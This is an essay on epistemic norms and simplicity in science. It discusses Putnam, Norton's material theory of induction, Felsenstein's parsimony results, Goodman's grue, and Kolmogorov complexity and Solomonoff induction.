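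Hilary Kornblith, another American naturalist, also treats norms as claims about means to ends, but he gives truth a larger role. People need mostly true beliefs to work out how to get what they want, so they have reason to care about truth whatever else they care about. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* considers a similar thought, that one has to look beyond epistemic reasons to find reasons for wanting true beliefs. Kornblith can accept this because, on his account, those reasons are practical.

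Putnam's earlier writings imply that simplicity and coherence are not means to anything. John Clendinnen (1986) argues against this in *Instrumental Evaluation in Scientific Knowledge*. A car buyer can weigh good acceleration against high fuel use, but if a simple theory makes a false prediction, scientists don't call it true on balance because of its simplicity. They do accept very complicated theories when the evidence requires them. Clendinnen also notes that when scientists use simplicity to choose between theories, the theories usually make different predictions about future observations. He infers that scientists prefer the simpler theory because they expect it to predict better.

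Others object to treating norms as means. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) points out that an irrational belief can help someone reach an epistemic goal, such as having many true beliefs and few false ones. A chemist might believe, against all the evidence, that she is about to win a Nobel Prize, and the belief might keep her working long enough to make a hundred real discoveries. The belief serves the goal of truth very well but is still unreasonable. Berker argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013) that theories that explain justification by its contribution to such goals are generally committed to trade-offs of this sort, and that hardly anyone would accept all of them. A naturalist could restrict the goal to the truth of the belief in question, but would also have to defend that restriction.

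Anyone who wants to test norms by their results faces a more serious difficulty. Laudan realised that he needed at least one rule to start with. He proposed that if a method has promoted a goal in the past and its rivals have not, people should expect it to do better in future too. He thought that all sides already accepted this rule. Clendinnen uses a puzzle from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman to show that past success is not enough. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the laws "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are green until midnight tonight and blue afterwards" equally well.

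The same puzzle applies to a method's track record. If simple theories have always predicted better than complicated ones, that fits both the hypothesis that they always will and the hypothesis that they will until midnight tonight and then do worse. The record doesn't rule out the second hypothesis. Nobody takes it seriously, but the natural objection, that it is needlessly complicated, relies on the standard being tested.

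Clendinnen therefore accepts that the circle is a problem for his view, and considers ways to avoid it. Reichenbach tried to do without a track record by proving deductively that his straight rule will succeed if any method of prediction can. Putnam replies that the rule is inconsistent, and that the proof depends on the feature that makes it inconsistent. Clendinnen suggested showing that every alternative to ordinary scientific reasoning is irrational because it defeats itself. This would avoid the circle, but in 1986 he presented it only as a possibility to explore.

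### Boyd's background theories

The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that scientists draw on theories they already accept when they judge whether a hypothesis is plausible. A chemist investigating why a reaction has slowed down will check the temperature and look for impurities. She won't check the phase of the Moon, because nothing in chemistry suggests it could matter. If her background theories are approximately true, they will usually lead her to good hypotheses. The results then improve the theories, which improves later judgments. Boyd thought this was the best explanation of why scientific methods so often lead to successful predictions.

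Boyd's account partly agrees with Putnam's. If plausibility judgments depend on background theories, they may be very reliable in chemistry and much less so in a subject whose theories are poor, so we should not expect a single reliability figure to cover them all. Boyd also does not define reasonableness in non-normative terms, which Putnam said nobody had seriously tried to do. But his account suggests that naturalists may not need such a definition, because they can explain why a judgment tends to be right without being able to replace it with a formula.

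Boyd's account depends on how close the background theories are to the truth. Laudan objected that some theories predicted well even though the things they described do not exist, such as the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Neptune and Vulcan raise a similar problem. Newton's laws made an unseen planet a plausible explanation in both cases, but astronomers found only Neptune. Boyd could reply that Newton's laws are approximately true, since the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit is tiny. He would then have to say how good an approximation must be for us to trust plausibility judgments based on it.

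Boyd's argument is also circular. He infers that the background theories are approximately true because this best explains their success, but deciding which explanation is best requires the kind of judgment he is defending. He accepted this. He thought philosophers were entitled to use the same methods of inference as scientists, and that the resulting picture of science should be judged as a whole.

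### Checking one subject against another

Scientists can sometimes test a standard in one subject against results from another, much as a driver who doubts her petrol gauge can check the fuel level by lowering a stick into the tank.

Suppose a scholar has many pairs of medieval manuscripts, where each pair consists of two copies of the same text. He judges which copy is older by looking for the simplest history of copying errors that would explain the differences. A physicist then dates the parchment by measuring its radioactive carbon. She didn't use the scholar's reasoning, and her results could easily contradict his, so this is a real test of his preference for simple histories.

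The physicist also has standards of simplicity and coherence. She may draw a smooth curve through her calibration measurements, or reject a sample as contaminated because it disagrees with all the others. But her assumptions are about carbon, and if they are wrong, there is no reason to expect her mistakes to match the scholar's mistakes about scribes.

Agreement between the physicist and the scholar is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each is right about 80% of the pairs and their errors are independent. They will both be right about 64% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both be wrong about 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree about 68%. Where they agree, they will be right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). Now suppose the physicist has seen the scholar's list and unconsciously adjusts her results to match it. They will agree about every pair but still be right about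 only 80%, so their agreement is worthless as a test of the scholar's list.

This kind of check gives the scholar evidence about manuscripts, but it bears on a chemist's use of simplicity only if the two subjects are alike in the relevant way, which is Putnam's problem of reference classes again. Nor would it persuade someone who suspects that simplicity is misleading in every subject, since he would distrust the physicist as much as the scholar. The test can resolve a doubt about one use of a standard only by relying on other uses that are not in doubt.

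Most practical doubts are of that kind. An ecologist who wonders whether to prefer models with fewer parameters can compare the models' forecasts with what happens. She does not need to refute a universal sceptic first, and Firth's argument gives her no reason to avoid the comparison. Putnam is right that she will rely on some epistemic values when she makes it, but that doesn't mean she can't learn anything about the value she is testing.

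### From standards to values

Putnam also concludes that "knowledge of facts presupposes knowledge of values". He divides this into two claims. One is that people have to make value judgments to justify factual claims. The other is that they must regard these value judgments as capable of being right, because otherwise they would have to treat the factual claims as subjective too. His opponents include Carnap, who, according to McMullin (1982), thought it meaningless to call any value objectively valid. If Carnap is right about values and Putnam is right about science, scientists cannot meaningfully say that one theory deserves acceptance more than another.

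The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, denies that facts depend on values. He wrote the paper in the mid-1990s in response to Putnam's earlier books, one of which says that without cognitive values "we have no world and no facts". Bergström's example is the statement that smoking causes cancer. He distinguishes three things that someone might mean by saying that it presupposes the value of coherence or simplicity:

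- Scientists accept the statement partly because they accept these values.
- The statement cannot be true unless the value judgments are true.
- The truth of the value judgments is evidence for the statement.

Bergström accepts the first claim for the sake of argument and rejects the other two. Smoking causes cancer because of how human bodies are built, and it would do so no matter how people ought to reason. Medical researchers also don't cite the value of simplicity as evidence that smoking is dangerous. He adds that a child can learn to say truly that it is raining without knowing anything about scientific inquiry.

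This is a good objection to Putnam's earlier position, which identified truth with what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions. That made it tempting to treat the facts themselves as dependent on standards of justification. Putnam later gave up this theory and, as Salis explains in *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, came to see the truth of empirical statements as correspondence with reality. The first of the two claims in his 2002 book is only about *justifying* factual claims, and Bergström more or less grants it. He agrees that "we have good reasons to believe that smoking causes cancer" is an evaluative claim, and that it may presuppose the value of coherence.

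The smoking example also suggests that values do more than influence scientists' beliefs. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Early surveys showing that smokers had more cancer could not by themselves rule this out. As other kinds of evidence accumulated, Fisher's supporters would have needed more and more special assumptions to explain it. Researchers didn't have to list simplicity as evidence, but they needed a standard like it to conclude that the evidence favoured one explanation over the other.

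Whether that standard is a *value* in the same sense as kindness or justice is a separate question. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "value" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely, and that people who choose different ones can legitimately agree to disagree. Putnam would reply that ethical values aren't freely chosen either, so the objection assumes the view of values that he is attacking.

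Clendinnen distinguishes between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end. If scientists value simplicity only as a means to successful prediction, then "simplicity is good" resembles "quinine is good for malaria", a factual claim about what works. Someone could accept it and still think that all ultimate values are subjective. Putnam's 2002 position makes this hard for him to resist, because he says that epistemic values guide people towards a "right description of the world". He can fairly answer that people cannot test simplicity as doctors test quinine, since they need standards like simplicity to interpret any test. But that only makes simplicity unusually hard to check, and doesn't show that it is valuable for its own sake.

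## Whether facts about each subject explain why simplicity standards vary

If simplicity is good in the way that quinine is good for malaria, it may work in one subject and fail in another. Putnam took coherence and simplicity to be irreducible values, and he thought judgments about them vary too much by topic for anyone to measure their reliability. Norton accepts the variation but explains it differently. In his view, scientists who choose the simpler hypothesis and turn out to be right have relied on facts about their subject, and "simpler" is shorthand for those facts.

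### Bismuth and wax

Norton's view of simplicity follows from a general theory of *induction*, which is reasoning from observed cases to conclusions that go beyond them. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but chemists accept the first after testing a few samples, and nobody should accept the second.

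Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so there is no reason to expect them all to melt at the same temperature. But sulphur, also an element, has several solid forms with different melting points, so the conclusion about bismuth is only very likely.

Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform things would not repair it, because nobody can explain "uniform" for every subject at once without making it mean "of the kind for which the rule works". He thinks all general rules of induction are either too vague to use or specific enough to fail somewhere. His slogan "All induction is local" means that what justifies an inference is always a fact that holds in some limited domain.

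Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, gives an example from the history of chemistry. Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and, from this one sample, announced the shape of radium chloride crystals in general. Her sample was also in Paris, but she didn't announce that all radium chloride is there. Nineteenth-century chemists had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, but they had found no such regularity in where substances are located.

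A reliabilist would have to decide which type of process Curie used and how often it succeeds. Norton needs only a fact about crystals, so Putnam's complaint that such classes are too small does not apply directly. Norton does sometimes appeal to success rates. He says the conclusion about bismuth is "most likely" true in the sense that such conclusions have been true of most elements tested, but adds that this reading will not always be available.

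### Simplicity as a stand-in for facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton applies the theory to simplicity with the example of a walker on a beach. The walker sees a single line of footprints, left, right, left, right, and infers that one bird made them. Two one-legged birds, one hopping behind the other, could have left the same track, but one bird is the simpler explanation. Farther along, many tracks cross the sand in all directions. A single bird could have made them all, but the walker infers a flock. She knows that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. That knowledge explains both inferences, whereas a preference for fewer birds explains only the first.

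Norton therefore rejects the principle that the simpler of two adequate hypotheses is more likely to be true, which is close to the one Swinburne thinks people can know without experience. Newton stated a similar rule, that people should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible, and one of his examples was the light of a cooking fire and the Sun. But a fire shines because something is burning, and the Sun because of nuclear fusion. According to Norton, the inference looked safe because Newton assumed that only burning was likely to produce such intense light. If so, Newton's mistake was a false belief about light, and physicists could correct it without changing their standard of simplicity.

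Curve fitting is the hardest case for Norton, because scientists who fit curves seem to follow a general rule of preferring fewer parameters unless extra ones improve the fit a good deal. Given pairs of measurements, *x* and *y*, they look for the curve that connects them. They might start with a constant, *y* = *a*, then try a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, then add a term in *x*², and so on. Each extra parameter lets the curve pass closer to the points. Eventually the curve starts to follow the random errors in the measurements, which statisticians call *overfitting*, and its predictions get worse.

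Norton argues that this advice depends on facts about the data. It assumes that each measurement is the true value plus random error, which is not always true. For example, someone who fits a smooth curve to the density of the prime numbers has no errors to remove, because the data are exact and only the curve is approximate.

The advice also assumes that scientists have chosen suitable quantities to plot. Suppose a signal has a strength of 100 units one metre from its source and 25 units at two metres. If a medium such as fog is absorbing it, the logarithm of its strength falls in a straight line as distance increases. If it is spreading out through empty space, the logarithm of its strength falls in a straight line as the *logarithm* of distance increases:

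- Absorption: log *I* = *a* − *br*
- Spreading: log *I* = *a* − *b* log *r*

Here *I* is the strength and *r* is the distance. Both formulas can fit both measurements exactly, but at ten metres the first predicts about 0.0004 units and the second predicts 1 unit. Each has two parameters, so we need another way to choose between them, such as finding out whether there is fog.

Facts about the subject also affect which curves scientists try first. When nineteenth-century astronomers found a new comet, they tried a parabola, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola, rather than starting with a straight line. They knew that comets usually have very elongated orbits, and that close to the Sun, where they could see the comet, such an orbit is almost indistinguishable from a parabola. Norton thinks they tried the ellipse before the hyperbola because a comet in a closed orbit keeps coming back, so people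 are more likely to see it.

The curve astronomers usually try first for an orbit can change when the accepted physics changes. After astronomers failed to find Vulcan, Asaph Hall proposed in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016, rather than exactly 2. Under Hall's law, a planet with no other planets near it would follow an ellipse that slowly turns, so astronomers would have started with that curve instead. Hall's law failed, but general relativity has the same consequence.

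Tide tables show that scientists will accept many terms if they know what the terms stand for. The American agency that publishes the tables normally adds 37 waves to predict the tide at a given place, and some estuaries need more than 100. The Moon's pull produces a wave with a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the Sun's produces one with a period of exactly 12 hours. Mathematicians have a standard way of building any repeating pattern from waves without considering what causes them, but Norton found no serious attempt to use it for tides in the past century and a half.

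Scientists often know much less than this about the process they are studying, yet they still begin with a straight line. Norton says they can have a practical reason. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. If this straight line was wrong, new data would reveal the error much sooner than if he had fitted a curve with ten more parameters, so it is sensible to test simple hypotheses first even if they are no more likely to be true. But on Norton's account, scientists need a fact about galaxies to justify *believing* that the line holds at distances nobody has measured.

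### Sober on parsimony

Norton credits this view of simplicity to the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. In a 1988 passage that Norton quotes, Sober calls an appeal to simplicity "a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory". He argues that scientists who use parsimony to show that the data make one hypothesis more reasonable than another must be making substantive assumptions about the world. An astronomer's assumptions might concern gravity, and a biologist's might concern how species change. Since the assumptions differ between sciences, no single justification of parsimony works for all of them. Parsimony can be a good or bad guide in a particular investigation, depending on whether the assumptions behind it are true.

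Evolutionary trees give this argument an exact test. To find out which species are most closely related, biologists compare traits, such as whether each species has a certain bone. One method, which biologists also call parsimony, chooses the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) proved that this method sometimes chooses the wrong tree, and that collecting more data then makes the error more certain.

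### Felsenstein's four species

Suppose there are four species, A, B, C and D. In the true tree, A and B branch off from one point, C and D from another, and an internal branch connects the two points. Each character is in state 0 or 1, and may switch in either direction along any branch. The probability that a character ends a branch in a different state from the one it started in is *p* on the branches to A and C, and *q* on the branches to B and D and on the internal branch. If *p* is larger than *q*, A and C may have been evolving for longer, or faster, than B and D.

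Most characters don't help to choose a tree. If all four species are in the same state, or only one differs, every tree requires the same number of changes. The useful characters divide the species two and two. If A and B share one state and C and D share the other, the true tree needs only one change, on its internal branch, while the other two possible trees need at least two. Each useful character therefore supports one tree, and parsimony selects the tree supported by the most characters.

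Now let *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, and suppose a character is in state 0 at the point where A and B branch off. One way to get a vote for the false grouping of A with C is for A and C to end in state 1 and B and D in state 0. The calculation has two parts:

- A changes and B does not: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
- C ends in state 1 and D in state 0: (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.33. The first term covers the case where nothing changes on the internal branch, and the second covers the case where something does.

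Multiplying these gives about 0.119. The opposite pattern, with B and D in state 1, adds about 0.005, for a total of 0.124. The same method gives the probabilities of the other votes:

| Species that share a state | Grouping it favours | Probability per character |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, and C with D | True | 0.068 |
| A with C, and B with D | False | 0.124 |
| A with D, and B with C | False | 0.052 |

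The most common useful pattern arises mainly because lineages A and C happened to change separately. A biologist who uses parsimony will take this pattern as a sign that the two are close relatives.

Felsenstein showed that, for *q* below one half, parsimony leads to the false grouping of A with C in the long run whenever *p*² > *q*(1 − *q*). In this example, *p*² is 0.16 and *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.09. When *q* is small, *q*(1 − *q*) is almost equal to *q*, so the condition is roughly that two separate changes on the long branches are more probable than one change on the internal branch. Parsimony can fail even when change is uncommon. If *q* is 0.01, it fails once *p* exceeds about 0.1.

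As biologists examine more characters, the share of votes for each tree gets closer to the probability that a character votes for it. With 100 characters, they should expect about 7 votes for the true tree and 12 for the false one, and the true tree will be ahead by luck about 8% of the time. With 1,000 characters, they should expect about 68 and 124, and the true tree will almost never be ahead. Splitting the 1,000 characters into two halves and analysing each separately won't reveal the error. Both halves will nearly always support the same false tree, because the same unequal rates of change affect both.

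If the probability of change were 0.1 on every branch, 8.0% of characters would support the true tree and only 1.6% would support the false grouping of A with C, so parsimony would converge on the true tree. Crick warned that Occam's razor is more dangerous in biology than in physics, but in this example its reliability varies within a single field of biology. *p* and *q* explain the difference without any need for an irreducible value. For this model, they also settle which cases to count together, a question that troubled reliabilists.

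Felsenstein acknowledged that the model is very simple. Real characters hardly ever change independently of one another or with the same probabilities. He left readers to decide whether he had exposed a weakness in parsimony or vindicated it by showing that it fails only under extreme conditions.

Felsenstein recommended *maximum likelihood* as an alternative to parsimony. This method looks for the tree and the probabilities of change that would make the observed characters most probable. Under Felsenstein's model, it finds the true tree in the long run whatever *p* and *q* are. But it requires a believable model of how characters evolve, which he thought biologists would hardly ever have. He therefore allowed that parsimony might still be useful if it worked reasonably well under many different models. A biologist without a believable model still has to decide which method to trust without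 knowing *p* and *q*.

### How people know the local facts

Curie relied on a regularity about crystals that chemists had discovered by examining some crystals and generalising. On Norton's theory, a further fact must have justified that generalisation. If that fact was a wider one, say about how matter behaves, someone must have inferred it too. The series seems either to continue forever or to end in a universal principle of the kind Norton rejects, such as "nature is uniform".

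Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, replies that this objection assumes an "unsustainable, hierarchical empiricism", presumably the view that every fact in science rests on more basic facts, down to bare observation. If support can run in several directions, facts about elements can support conclusions about crystals, and vice versa. Boyd's account, in which background theories and methods improve one another, is similar.

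This may well describe science correctly, but it narrows Norton's disagreement with Putnam. If the facts support one another, their coherence is part of the reason to accept them. Norton could answer that nobody has to judge how well all of science fits together, since each inference depends only on the facts relevant to it. But an astrologer could also justify each of her inferences with other claims from astrology. Norton can say that the astrologer's claims are false and therefore justify nothing, but she is no better placed to discover this than the fortune-teller with her crystal ball.

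A list of all the local facts, treated as a single rule for every subject, would not be the kind of general measure that a reliabilist could apply to simplicity. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton's later book, denies that these facts can be combined into one universal system. Even if someone wrote such a list, it would amount to an encyclopedia of science and would need revising after every discovery.

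### Dawid's dome

A good induction that no local fact supports would also challenge Norton. Dawid (2015), in *Turning Norton's Dome Against Material Induction*, found a candidate in one of Norton's own thought experiments. A tiny mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome. If the dome has a particular shape, Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, without a push. The laws don't assign probabilities to these possibilities.

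Suppose an experimenter sets this up 20,000 times, and each time the mass stays still for 16.8 seconds and then slides down the same side. Almost anyone would expect it to do the same again. Yet the background theory gives no reason to expect any particular time or direction, so it is hard to see which local fact could justify the prediction.

In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, Peden reports that Norton gave two answers. If the experimenter begins to doubt the theory, she will look for a better one, which can justify her prediction. If she remains certain that the theory is complete, she has no more reason to make the prediction than a gambler has to expect black after 20,000 blacks on a roulette wheel he is certain is fair. Peden defends Norton's general position but finds both answers inadequate. The theory allowed the results all along, so they do not count against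 it. And the gambler knows the spins are independent, whereas the theory of the dome gives the experimenter no such information.

Peden's own solution is that a mathematical fact about the trials justifies the prediction. Of all the possible groups of 20,000 from a larger finite population, more than 99% match the population to within one percentage point. Groups typically differ most from the population when it is evenly divided, and even then the standard deviation of the difference is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/20,000), or about 0.0035, so a difference of 0.01 would be unusual. The experimenter can therefore infer that her trials are probably typical, that at least 99% of all the trials go the same way, and that the next one will too.

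It is debatable whether this fact is local, since the arithmetic is the same for crystals and birds. Peden answers that people must learn from experience that a population exists and is large enough. He also admits that the arithmetic works equally well for contrived categories like Goodman's, such as "slides after 16.8 seconds if the trial is before midnight, and stays put otherwise". To exclude these, he assumes that the experimenter already knows which categories are scientifically suitable. That is fair in Dawid's example, because the rest of physics can supply this knowledge. But the defence does not explain how scientists came to prefer ordinary categories to contrived ones, and a preference for simplicity is one obvious possible explanation.

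### Which facts are relevant

A sample of bismuth is a piece of an element, a piece of metal, and something a certain supplier sold on a certain day. Norton's theory works if chemists know that being a particular element matters to the sample's melting point and that the supplier and date of sale do not. They usually know this from other facts. Putnam asks whether facts are always enough or whether someone eventually has to judge what is reasonable.

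Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, agrees with Norton that there are no universal rules of induction but denies that facts alone can replace them. He thinks scientists also need theories, idealisations (assumptions they know or suspect to be false but find useful), purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms. In one of his examples, taken from the statistician David Freedman, 17 of 100 probation cases lead to a citation for breaking the rules. If the citations are independent, the standard error of this 17% rate, a measure of its uncertainty, is 3.8 percentage points. If an officer who has just issued one citation is more likely to issue another, it can be 5.8 points. A difference between two groups might therefore be significant under the first assumption but not the second. Neither assumption is a known fact about the officers. The second may be more realistic,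 but it is still an idealisation, and Reiss says whether it is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to know.

One of Norton's own examples gives Reiss some support. Engineers use a standard chart to predict how much pressure a fluid will lose in a pipe, and Norton says they can use it safely because a prediction within a few per cent is good enough for most purposes. Whether a few per cent is good enough depends on what people want the pipes to do, not on any fact about fluids.

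Reiss's ethical norms are less helpful to Putnam. Reiss follows the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued that scientists should demand more evidence before accepting that a drug is safe when being wrong would be worse. Norton replies that a scientist can report how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis without deciding what anyone should do about it. If Norton is right, Rudner's argument is about when to act rather than what the evidence supports, which is the subject of Putnam's argument.

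Newton's theory of gravity is a better test. Newton cited his rules about simplicity when he concluded that the force keeping the Moon in its orbit is the same force that makes stones fall. Norton argues that the inference really rested on a factual assumption, that the Moon's matter would behave like ordinary matter if someone brought it to Earth. If a force separate from gravity also acted on that matter, a piece of the Moon would fall to Earth at twice the normal speed. Because Newton's assumption was true, it justified his inference. On Norton's theory, such a fact can justify an inference even if the scientist is unaware of it.

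But Newton couldn't test the assumption on a piece of the Moon, and an ancient tradition held that heavenly bodies were made of a different kind of matter. He had to judge the assumption reasonable almost three centuries before astronauts brought back any rocks. Norton's theory can explain why Newton's judgment led him to the truth, but not how he could tell, with the evidence he had, that this was the assumption to make. Einstein had the same difficulty when he decided that special relativity was secure enough to constrain any theory of gravity.

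## Whether a formula for simplicity can exist

If a formula could rank assumptions by how simple or reasonable they were, Newton and Einstein could have used it instead of relying on judgments that nobody can fully explain. Philosophers and mathematicians have made several serious attempts to find one.

### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap wanted a formula for the *degree of confirmation*, a number that measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. The formula would depend only on the logical form of the evidence and the hypothesis. One of his formulas applies to drawing balls from an urn. If *m* of the first *n* balls are red, the probability that the next one is red is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three red balls in four draws, that probability is 4/6, or about 0.67. According to Putnam, Carnap found algorithms only for simple sampling problems like this one, and nobody now expects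 his project to succeed.

In 1963 Putnam tried to prove that no adequate formula for simplicity could exist. He set two requirements for such a formula. It should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate, because he thought scientists' existing methods would. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. His *diagonal argument* shows that no formula meets both requirements. Given any computable formula, one can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what the formula predicts.

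We can do this to the urn formula by writing 1 for a red ball and 0 for any other. Whenever the formula gives red a probability above one half, we make the next ball a 0, and otherwise we make it a 1.

| Draw | Reds so far | Formula's probability of red | Next ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 |

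The balls alternate in color. A child would soon notice the pattern, but the formula never gives the color that comes next a probability above one half, because it counts the red balls and ignores their order.

A better formula could use what has usually followed a ball of the latest colour. If that colour has come up *b* times before, and a red ball followed it *a* of those times, let the probability of red be (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 2). When the colours alternate, this formula soon gives the correct next colour a high probability. But the same construction produces a different sequence that defeats it, beginning 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. This sequence looks disorderly, but anyone who has the formula can compute every term. Each further improvement to the formula will also have a sequence that defeats it.

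One of Putnam's examples was a law that the balls in prime-numbered positions are red. He held that scientists could establish such a law with their existing methods, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the law seriously. He wanted to cover only laws that make each result depend on a fixed number of results just before it. Carnap was probably right about physicists, but someone has to decide which laws are worth considering before anyone can use the formula, and that decision looks like a judgment of reasonableness.

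### What the diagonal argument rules out

Putnam thought scientists had a method that escapes his argument. They can keep a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and predict with the first one that fits all the data so far. If the true law is computable and someone eventually proposes it, the scientists will settle on it.

In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) agrees that no universal learning machine can exist but denies that scientists have this advantage over Carnap. If a computable procedure produces the list of hypotheses, the procedure and the list together make up a computable method, and the diagonal argument defeats that method too. If the list comes from scientists' imagination, Carnap's formula could use the same list. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument applies to every method, not just Carnap's.

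The argument rules out a single computable rule that would eventually detect every computable pattern in any subject. Each computable sequence still has some rule that predicts it perfectly, and a rule that fails on some sequences may still do well in practice. A rule for choosing between theories of gravity might work for centuries even though someone could design a sequence to defeat it, because the planets' motions presumably weren't designed that way. Goldman can accept all this because he measured reliability only across "normal worlds", not across every sequence a mathematician could construct.

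The argument is also about prediction, and simplicity might be easier to formalise than prediction. Counting a theory's adjustable parameters is a computable rule, but the count depends on how people describe the theory.

### Grue

Goodman's puzzle about emeralds shows that how simple a law looks depends on the words used to state it. The law "All emeralds are green until midnight tonight and blue afterwards" looks more complicated than "All emeralds are green". But Goodman introduced a word, *grue*, that removes this difference. Something is grue if someone examines it before midnight tonight and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "All emeralds are green", but the two laws make different predictions about emeralds first examined tomorrow.

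The objection that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition mentions a time depends on which language we start with. Suppose some people grow up speaking a language with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the time and green otherwise. In their language, "green" needs the long definition that mentions a time, because it applies to things that are grue if examined before the time and bleen otherwise. People who rank laws by the length of their wording will therefore rank them differently in different languages.

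Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. "Green" has a long record of this and "grue" has none. This reason for preferring one vocabulary comes from the history of its use, not from the form of the laws. It also helps little with new scientific terms, which have no record when scientists first need them. Norton would presumably look instead for facts about minerals, such as what makes emeralds green and whether that changes at midnight.

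Sterkenburg treats Goodman's criticisms of Carnap from the 1940s as an early version of the complaint that Carnap's formulas miss regularities they should detect. The criticisms also raise the problem of how a formula can distinguish the regularities it should extend from those it should not.

### The length of a computer program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure of simplicity that depends much less on vocabulary. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A sequence of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them will be much shorter than one that lists them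 all.

The measure still depends on the programming language, as two toy languages show. In both, a description that begins with 0 means "print what follows". In the first language, a description that begins with 1 means "print what follows twice". In the second, it means "print what follows, then print it backwards".

| Sequence | Shortest description in the doubling language | Shortest description in the mirroring language |
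|---|---|---|
| 00100010 | 10010 (5 digits) | 000100010 (9 digits) |
| 00100100 | 000100100 (9 digits) | 10010 (5 digits) |

The first sequence is simpler in the doubling language, and the second is simpler in the mirroring language. Both commands are quite natural, so it is hard to say which language ranks the sequences correctly.

The *invariance theorem* limits such disagreements. It applies to universal languages, in which one can write any program at all. For any two of these, U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every sequence *x*,

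|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Here K_U(*x*) is the complexity of *x* in language U. The proof uses two translators, one written in U that translates from V and one written in V that translates from U. Putting the first translator in front of the shortest V program for a sequence gives a U program for the same sequence. The complexity in U is therefore at most the complexity in V plus the length of that translator, and the same holds in the other direction. The constant *c* is the length of the longer translator, so it does not depend on the sequence.

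Suppose *c* is 1,000 digits. If one sequence is more than 2,000 digits simpler than another in U, it is also simpler in V, because changing the language can add at most 1,000 digits to the simpler sequence and take at most 1,000 from the other. But if the difference is only 50 digits, the theorem does not rule out the other sequence being simpler in V. This matters when scientists compare two short equations, because their programs may differ by much less than the length of a translator.

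Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the invariance theorem gives less reassurance than its name suggests. For any two fixed languages, the difference in description length per digit shrinks to zero as sequences get longer. But for a given sequence, the difference can be as large as we like, depending on which languages we choose. Someone can always design a universal language with a one-digit command for the sequence they want to call simple, or one with a short command for "grue".

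A second defect of Kolmogorov complexity as a formula is that no program can compute it for every sequence. Suppose a short program could. Another short program could then use it to find and print the first sequence with a complexity above a million. But a complexity that high means that no short program can print the sequence, which is a contradiction. In practice, people estimate complexity with compression software. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the sequence, so their combined length is an upper limit on its complexity, but the software may have missed a shorter description.

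### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Solomonoff used program length to define a prediction method that he hoped would be at least as good as any other, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. Roughly, the method considers every program that agrees with the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program of 10 binary digits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and a program of 20 digits about one in a million. If the data follow a computable pattern, the predictions eventually converge on it, so the method meets Putnam's first requirement.

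Putnam's proof implies that Solomonoff's method is not computable. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them in advance. Solomonoff's defenders reply that a computer can at least approximate the method by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

Sterkenburg explains why this does not help enough. The approximations to the probability of a whole sequence never go down, so each one is at least as good as the last. But predicting the next digit requires dividing one of these probabilities by another. When both are rising, their ratio can go up or down, so a later approximation of the ratio may be worse than an earlier one. These approximations eventually converge, but nobody can tell when they are close. Anyone who needs a prediction by a deadline therefore has to decide when to stop. If she follows a computable rule for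 stopping, her method is computable, and there is a sequence on which it fails.

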